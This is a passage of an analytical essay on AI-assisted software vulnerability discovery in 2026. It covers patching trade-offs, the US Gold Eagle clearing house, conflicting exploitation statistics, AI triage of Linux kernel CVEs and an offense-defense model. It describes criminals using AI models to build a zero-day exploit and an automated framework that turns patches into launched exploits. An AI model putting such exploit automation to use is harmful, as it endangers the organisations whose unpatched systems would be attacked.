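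This could be a coincidence, because automated scanners try common tricks on public websites all the time. A probe is also not a break-in. Madhavapeddy's second observation is harder to dismiss. In a passage quoted in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026), he wrote that his own agents could find the flaw when given only a rough idea of it, so he could have exploited it well before the public patch. As a maintainer, he knew better than a stranger which hints to give, but an attacker who watches a project's discussions may pick up similarly good hints.

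If he is right, the third interval begins when developers start talking about a problem, days before users can install a fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that he wants projects to patch and release faster. That seems achievable for the kernel, which puts out a release every week. For the calendar library, a volunteer would have to stop other work whenever somebody mentioned a bug in public. The hospital would also have to install releases faster to benefit from them.

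### Installing updates without testing them

According to ESET's article, the volume of patches could force security teams to choose between leaving systems unpatched and installing patches without testing them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also warned organisations to prepare for a wave of patches.

The right choice depends on the flaw. Suppose testing takes the hospital two weeks, a successful attack would stop its appointments for 20 days, and an untested update has a 10% chance of stopping them for one day. If the hospital installs the update at once, it loses an average of 0.1 days of appointments. If criminals are exploiting the flaw and the chance of such an attack during those two weeks is 5%, the hospital would lose an average of one day by waiting, ten times as much. If the chance is only 0.1%, it would lose an average of 0.02 days by waiting, so testing first is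 better. The average losses are equal when the chance is 0.5%.

With these numbers, the hospital should install a few urgent updates immediately and test the rest, if someone can tell it which are urgent. CISA has similarly encouraged civilian federal agencies to prioritize repairs by demonstrable risk and exploitability, according to the legal briefing *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). Instead of updating every computer at once or delaying them all, the hospital can also update three reception computers on Friday and the others on Sunday if nothing has gone wrong.

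Installing fixes takes less work than one might expect from the number of flaws. Microsoft bundles most of its Windows fixes into one monthly update, so an office repairs hundreds of flaws with one restart. On LWN, wtarreau concluded that the only sane policy is to update regularly and stop deciding about CVEs one by one. But if one fix in a bundle breaks a hospital's booking system, the hospital may have to go without all the others until the supplier corrects the problem.

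A browser that updates itself overnight closes most of the gap between a fix's release and its installation, without the user having to decide anything. Automatic updates are probably the best way to handle so many patches on phones, home computers and ordinary office software, where a malfunction is usually an inconvenience. But a bad update can reach everyone at once, so suppliers that update automatically need to release to a small share of machines first.

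Some machines can't be updated right away. A factory may run a production line for months between planned stops, and a hospital can't restart a patient monitor whenever its maker releases a fix. In the calculation above, a faulty update meant one lost day of appointments. If a faulty update could injure someone, staff would be right to test it first, even if attackers were already exploiting the flaw. They would need another way to reduce the risk in the meantime, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet. Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive said that bespoke industrial systems that operators can't patch at all also need other protections.

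Some cameras, routers and other devices have makers that stopped supporting them or went out of business. For owners of these devices, the second interval never ends. The Arizona team's complaint is strongest for these devices, because publication gives attackers information when there is no update to install. Publication can still prompt owners who hear about it to unplug the device.

Even a prompt update may come too late. Kutscher reports that spies who break into routers and similar equipment have installed malicious programs that routinely survive restarts and standard clean-ups, and that some have stayed for nearly 400 days. The update would stop new intruders from using the hole, but the hospital would still have to look for any who were already inside.

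### Gold Eagle

The US government's main response to these problems is Gold Eagle, the clearing house that ESET's article mentions. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 on AI and security required its creation, and it opened in mid-July. It is meant to collect reports of flaws found with AI, check them, remove duplicates, decide which matter most and get fixes to the people who need them. According to the White House (2026), it should also stop organisations from scanning the same software twice.

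SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that participation is voluntary and that Gold Eagle coordinates repairs without ordering any company to make them. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run the initiative day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* places it in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. By September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* listed the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers.

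Reports pass through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs and CISA already used for coordinated disclosure. Gold Eagle is designed to speed up the initial sorting of those reports, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

Specialists interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive a month after the launch disagreed about whether the country needs the programme. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security company Corridor, said that private companies were already doing the job well. He said Congress had given the government's part of the job to CISA, and that the administration should restaff the agency. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, saw value in a body that checks reports before they reach maintainers and sends fixes to everyone affected.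 But she thought the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts for the programme, which could leave reports waiting for weeks or months.

Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, expected most people who find flaws to keep reporting them to the maintainer first. He thought the government could help most by telling people about flaws and what to do about them. Lorenc has an interest in how the work is divided, because Chainguard runs a coordination project, as do the Linux Foundation and, jointly, IBM and Red Hat. But his suggestion does address the interval that Verizon's figures show getting worse. A small hospital is more likely to install the right update on a Sunday if a trusted body has named it, though better coordination will not provide the staff to install it.

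Gold Eagle also creates a risk by storing details of unrepaired flaws in one place. Moussouris called such a store "a juicy target for adversaries", since one break-in could yield what would otherwise take attacks on a thousand projects. In November a cyber incident hit systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Gold Eagle's reports are on a different system, so the incident isn't evidence that they leaked, but it will do little to reassure a company deciding whether to hand over details of a flaw it can't yet fix.

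Gold Eagle's achievements are hard to establish. The White House announced in July that the programme had begun to receive and rank flaws, but did not say how many. In August, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline immediately, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The most useful baseline would be the number of days between a fix's release and its installation, because Gold Eagle could process many reports without shortening that delay.

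## Whether attackers or defenders gain

If a hospital takes three months to install a fix, the delay harms it only if someone exploits that flaw, and attackers never exploit most flaws. Attacks through known vulnerabilities increased in 2026, but estimates range from 10% to over 70%.

### Attacks in the first half of the year

The low estimate comes from the security company VulnCheck, which keeps its own list of known exploited vulnerabilities. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the company added 495 flaws to the list between January and June, 10% more than in the previous six months. The number of new CVEs rose 45% over the same period. For every hundred CVEs published, VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its list, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

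Roughly 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, about the same number as in 2024 and 2025. One likely reason is that a gang with one reliable exploit has little use for a second while ten thousand machines are still vulnerable to the first.

Attackers may have become faster, since the median time from a flaw's publication to its confirmed exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Some of that fall could reflect the large number of new flaws available to attack.

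Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities that researchers had credited to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%. He concluded that attackers are no more likely to use these flaws than others, and that the danger of AI discovery had been "overhyped relative to the evidence available today".

The 1.3% and the 1.4% aren't really comparable, though, because the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the PDF edition of the study, lists 148 of the 495 flaws as more than a year old when the first evidence of an attack appeared. That leaves at most 347 attacked flaws that were published in the half-year, or about 1% of the roughly 35,000 published in that period. If the AI-found flaws were mostly new, attackers used them slightly more often than other new flaws. But with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could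 easily be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, so attackers may use them modestly more or less often than other new flaws.

It also came early. For 304 of the 495 flaws, the first evidence of an attack appeared more than a month after publication, so most attacks on the flaws published in June were probably still to come. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing started only in April, and Microsoft's MDASH and OpenAI's Daybreak in May. Garrity says it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with disclosure.

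A more basic limit is that criminals don't announce which flaws they found with AI. The 1,061 flaws come from people who reported them, so the study tests whether attackers use the flaws defenders find and provides very little evidence about those attackers find themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group likewise warns that its 2025 count of exploited zero-days may be incomplete.

### Later and conflicting counts

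The high estimate comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group, which concluded in *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month from January to August, up 71% from 10.5 a month in 2025. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Woollacott reports that Google expects both increases to continue in the short to medium term.

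Most of the growth was in exploited n-days, which are flaws that already have a fix. Subtracting Google's zero-day averages from its totals gives about 2.5 exploited n-days a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. Exploited zero-days rose only from 8 a month to 11, and the 2026 average drops to 9.4 without August, when there were 22.

VulnCheck's list grew by about 82 flaws a month, more than four times Google's figure, so the two are evidently counting different things. Google's average is only 18 flaws a month, so a few busy groups of attackers could shift it. Other trackers also differ. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) lists 239 exploited flaws for the first half of the year, compared with 82 on CISA's list. KBY Technologies later counted 324 on CISA's list. If the two firms used the same counting method, which they may not have, CISA's additions sped up sharply after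 June.

Microsoft's figures are better news for defenders. Between April and November, it published about six times as many flaws in its own products as in the same months of 2025, but marked slightly fewer as exploited. Attackers either hadn't found most of the extra flaws or didn't need them.

Half of the flaws that Google identified as probably found by AI allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of other flaws. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Even so, Google rated only 3% of the flaws in each group above medium risk. It rated 58% of the AI-found flaws medium and 39% low, against 28% and 69% for the rest. Google attributes much of the pattern to researchers using AI agents to search critical infrastructure. If so, the figures reflect where people searched more than what AI is good at finding.

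When defenders find a flaw, attackers can still be exploiting it within days of its disclosure. An AI system from Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access products. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week, Mascellino reports. Google called such cases an early indicator and said there was no established trend yet.

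### Criminals with their own AI tools

In May 2026 Google described a zero-day exploit that criminals had apparently developed with AI, the first such exploit it had identified. The flaw was in a widely used open-source, web-based tool for administering computers. It let someone with a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Several criminal groups planned to use the exploit against many victims at once, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

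Google told the supplier about the flaw, and the supplier fixed it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' own mistakes probably hindered them too.

Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. In its published explanation, Google cited textbook-style explanations in the code and a severity score that the model had made up. These are good signs that AI wrote the code but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google also argued that the developer's mistake, wrongly assuming that certain logins could be trusted, was the sort of logic error that language models are better than fuzzers at noticing.

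By November, Google had found attackers automating more of the process. A system on an exposed server compared web applications before and after each patch, looked for the flaw the patch repaired, and wrote and launched an exploit without human involvement. In September, Google had said it had not yet seen fully autonomous attacks of this kind, according to Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*.

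The server also held data stolen from victims, but the data may have come from more ordinary break-ins, since the server held other attack tools. The operator had also labelled the automated system a "pilot". The discovery proves that somebody had used such a system, but not how well it worked.

Attacks on PaperCut, a print management product, show what attackers can already do with AI and some human help. Attackers had been using two flaws in it before a fix existed. After the flaws were disclosed in late August, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-built exploits began, and it hit hundreds of organisations. An office that updates every Sunday could have installed the fix two days after the campaign began.

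According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), Google says the attack frameworks criminals now use "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that defenders can detect. But defenders also face large numbers of AI-written exploits that don't work. These do no damage to machines, but they waste the time of people trying to judge which flaws are urgent.

### Choosing what to fix first

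Because attackers use so few flaws, defenders can gain more from choosing the right ones to fix than from fixing more of them. Suppose 1,000 flaws affect a hospital's software, attackers will use 14 of them, and the staff can quickly fix only 100. If the staff choose at random, they can expect to fix one or two of the 14 in time. If they use a ranking that puts ten of the 14 in its top 100, they will fix ten. This is the strongest reason for the "ruthless prioritization" that CISA's acting director called for at Black Hat.

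Severity scores are a poor way to decide which flaws to patch first. The usual system, CVSS, rates a flaw from 0 to 10 by how easily someone could exploit it and how much damage that could do. The basic score doesn't reflect whether attackers are interested in the flaw or whether a particular hospital uses the faulty part of the software. Copy Fail, the Linux flaw that became public with a working exploit in April, scored 7.8, about the same as hundreds of kernel flaws that nobody has ever exploited.

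Scores also treat each flaw separately. Writing for Google Cloud, deSouza (2026) warns in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* that AI agents can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack. A flaw that requires existing access to a machine may then be nearly as dangerous as one that can be exploited remotely.

CISA's newer guidance relies on more than scores. Its recommended deadlines for fixing a flaw can be as short as three days, depending on whether attackers are already using it, whether they could automate the attack, how much control it gives them and whether the machine is exposed to the internet. Waiting for evidence of attacks does not protect the first victims. In VulnCheck's study, 23% of the exploited flaws were under attack on or before the day of publication.

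AI can help sort vulnerabilities by urgency. In July 2026 Sultan Alsawaf, a kernel developer at the Linux supplier CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude models to assess all 481 kernel CVEs published so far that month. *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (Alsawaf, 2026) reports that none appeared to need an emergency patch on ordinary systems.

The models worked in stages, with cheaper ones going first:

| Stage | Flaws assessed | Flaws set aside |
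|---|---|---|
| Read the public description | 481 | 214 |
| Read the code change that fixed the flaw | 267 | 204 |
| Study in depth whether someone could exploit it | 63 | 36 |
| Try to refute each remaining finding | 27 | 18 |

The last figure follows from the nine flaws left in the main part of the report. Each is urgent only for certain users, such as companies that let strangers run virtual machines on particular AMD processors. The models also checked whether several of the flaws could be combined into a worse attack, as deSouza fears, and found no established case. The triage cost about $192, or 40 cents a flaw.

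That is very cheap, and the result is plausible given how few flaws attackers use. But models did the assessments, and Alsawaf doesn't report any independent check of the flaws they dismissed. The later stages caught errors, including two flaws that an earlier stage had rated too highly, but they could not catch a dangerous flaw if the first stage had dismissed it after reading only its description.

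Some of the reasons for dismissal are also weak. The models dismissed one flaw with "escalation potential" because kernel developers had already fixed it, but that fix doesn't protect a hospital still running last year's kernel. A better test would be to give the same system, using models trained before Copy Fail became well known, the CVEs from the spring and see whether it picks out that flaw.

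Jan Schaumann, whose message prompted the triage, doubted that sorting would help for long. If the models pick out a dozen urgent flaws today and 25 tomorrow, he wrote, "you haven't won much". His objection is fair for a small team, although most teams could manage nine conditional warnings in three weeks.

### When attackers would have found the same flaw

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) argues that attackers never reach a flaw that a supplier finds and patches. This is true of a browser that updates itself overnight, but even there the patch prevents an attack only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw. Fixing the unchecked title length in the calendar library, for example, protected users only if someone else would eventually have noticed it.

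Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this kind of rediscovery happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND Corporation, used data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected over about 14 years. It estimated that other people publicly disclose 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection in a typical year. An exploit and its underlying flaw stayed useful for nearly seven years on average.

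Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris got a much higher figure in *Taking Stock*. They looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 vulnerabilities, mainly in browsers and Android, and estimated that 15–20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year.

The two estimates differ partly because they measure different things. RAND's figure leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet, so it probably understates what attackers know. Herr and colleagues studied some of the software most heavily searched for flaws, where collisions should be unusually common. Neither study directly compared the flaws defenders found with those attackers found.

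Repairing a flaw is worth more when attackers are more likely to find it themselves. If, within a year, attackers would independently find 5.7% of the flaws defenders had found, defenders must repair about 18 to deprive attackers of one. At 20%, they need to repair only five. AI should raise the rate by making every search more thorough, although different models still find mostly different flaws. A higher rate would also make flaws harder to keep secret.

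### A model of growing investment on both sides

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, models what happens as both sides invest more in a conflict, with cyberattacks that exploit software flaws as one case. It finds that growing investment first helps the attacker and later the defender.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find each one with probability *a*, defenders find each one with probability *d*, and defenders repair everything they find. Attackers can then use only the flaws that they have found and defenders have missed. On average there are

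*N* × *a* × (1 − *d*)

of these. If both sides search equally well, *a* and *d* are the same number *p*, and the formula becomes *N* × *p* × (1 − *p*). When *p* is small, neither side finds much. As it grows, attackers find more flaws, and defenders still miss most of them. After *p* passes one half, defenders' repairs remove flaws faster than attackers' searches add them.

The middle column of the table gives the result for a program with 20 flaws. The last column gives the result for a machine that never installs updates, assuming attackers can also learn about every flaw that defenders repair.

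| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if every fix is installed | Flaws attackers can use if no fix is installed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 5.0 | 15.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 20.0 |

The fully updated machine follows the pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe. Attackers have as little to work with at 99% as at 1%. For the machine that never updates, better searching only makes things worse, because defenders' discoveries help the attackers. Most organisations are somewhere in between, and organisations had been taking longer to install fixes even before the surge in discoveries.

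The dangerous middle period also lasts longer in a program with more flaws. In a program with 20 flaws, attackers have on average fewer than one to use once each side finds about 95% of them. To reach that point in a program with 1,000 flaws, each side has to find 99.9%. This is a mathematical reason to expect BoringSSL to become safe long before the Linux kernel does.

In Echo's test, each model had roughly a one-in-six chance of finding a given flaw. If each side ran one such search, they would be well short of the halfway point, so some extra searching by both would help attackers. But at that rate, thirteen independent searches would find about 90% of the flaws for around $1,500, so a supplier could afford to get past the halfway point, at least in a small program. Attackers could afford the same searches, but the table shows that this would no longer help them much against users who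 install every fix.

Equal effort is a doubtful assumption, and the imbalance could favor either side. Suppliers have the source code and know what the program is supposed to do, but attackers can concentrate on neglected programs and need only one flaw. If defenders have a 90% chance of finding each of the 20 flaws and attackers independently have a 50% chance, attackers will have one usable flaw on average and a 64% chance of having at least one.

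The formula also holds only if the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model in the same harness, they will tend to find the same flaws, which leaves attackers with fewer that defenders have missed. Defenders therefore have some reason to search with the tools criminals are likely to use, as well as the best ones. Finally, the formula uses a fixed number of flaws, but programmers keep adding more, and each new one gives attackers another chance until someone finds and repairs it.

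### A dangerous transition

Many people in security expect roughly what the model predicts. deSouza writes that once AI becomes part of how developers write software, code will "be more difficult to exploit than ever", but that the transition creates "a critical window of risk". In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), Schneier similarly expected automated discovery to favour defenders in the long run, because suppliers could find and fix flaws before release. Until then, he expected people to use the same tools to attack old code that its owners could not or would not patch.

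There are good reasons to think they are right about the direction. A repair lasts and can protect everyone who uses the program, while an exploit loses value with each machine that gets the update. Defenders got the most capable models first in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI initially limited access to approved users. Garrity also thinks that, for now, giving defenders these models is more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. deSouza expects everyone to get access eventually, so the head start is valuable mainly if defenders use it to repair and update software.

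The best case against the transition view is that for many users the transition may never end. Riley reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to aim AI at flaws that already have a fix than to hunt for zero-days, because a patch leaves them much less code to examine. Users then have to install each patch before attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, and AI gives them less time to do so. Better software would need patches less often. But it would not help the owner of a router whose maker has closed down, and an office that always updates three months late would keep patching too late for as long as there were flaws left to fix.

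Google's data fit this objection fairly well, since attacks on flaws with a fix grew much faster than attacks on zero-days. The data also fit the transition view, which predicts a few bad years before things improve. But the transition view as people usually state it is hard to test, because neither deSouza nor Schneier gives a date by which attacks should start to fall, and so a rise in any year can count as part of the transition. Its supporters could make it easier to test by predicting, for example, that attacks on flaws with a fix will fall below their 2025 level by 2030.

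The gains are also likely to be uneven. A third of the exploited flaws in VulnCheck's study were in content management systems, the software behind many ordinary websites, and many of these flaws were in WordPress add-ons. A bakery or a village school may run such a site for years without anyone checking for updates. Microsoft can search its code with every new model and push the fixes to Windows users overnight, but the bakery depends on an add-on's author to write a fix and on someone in the shop to notice it.
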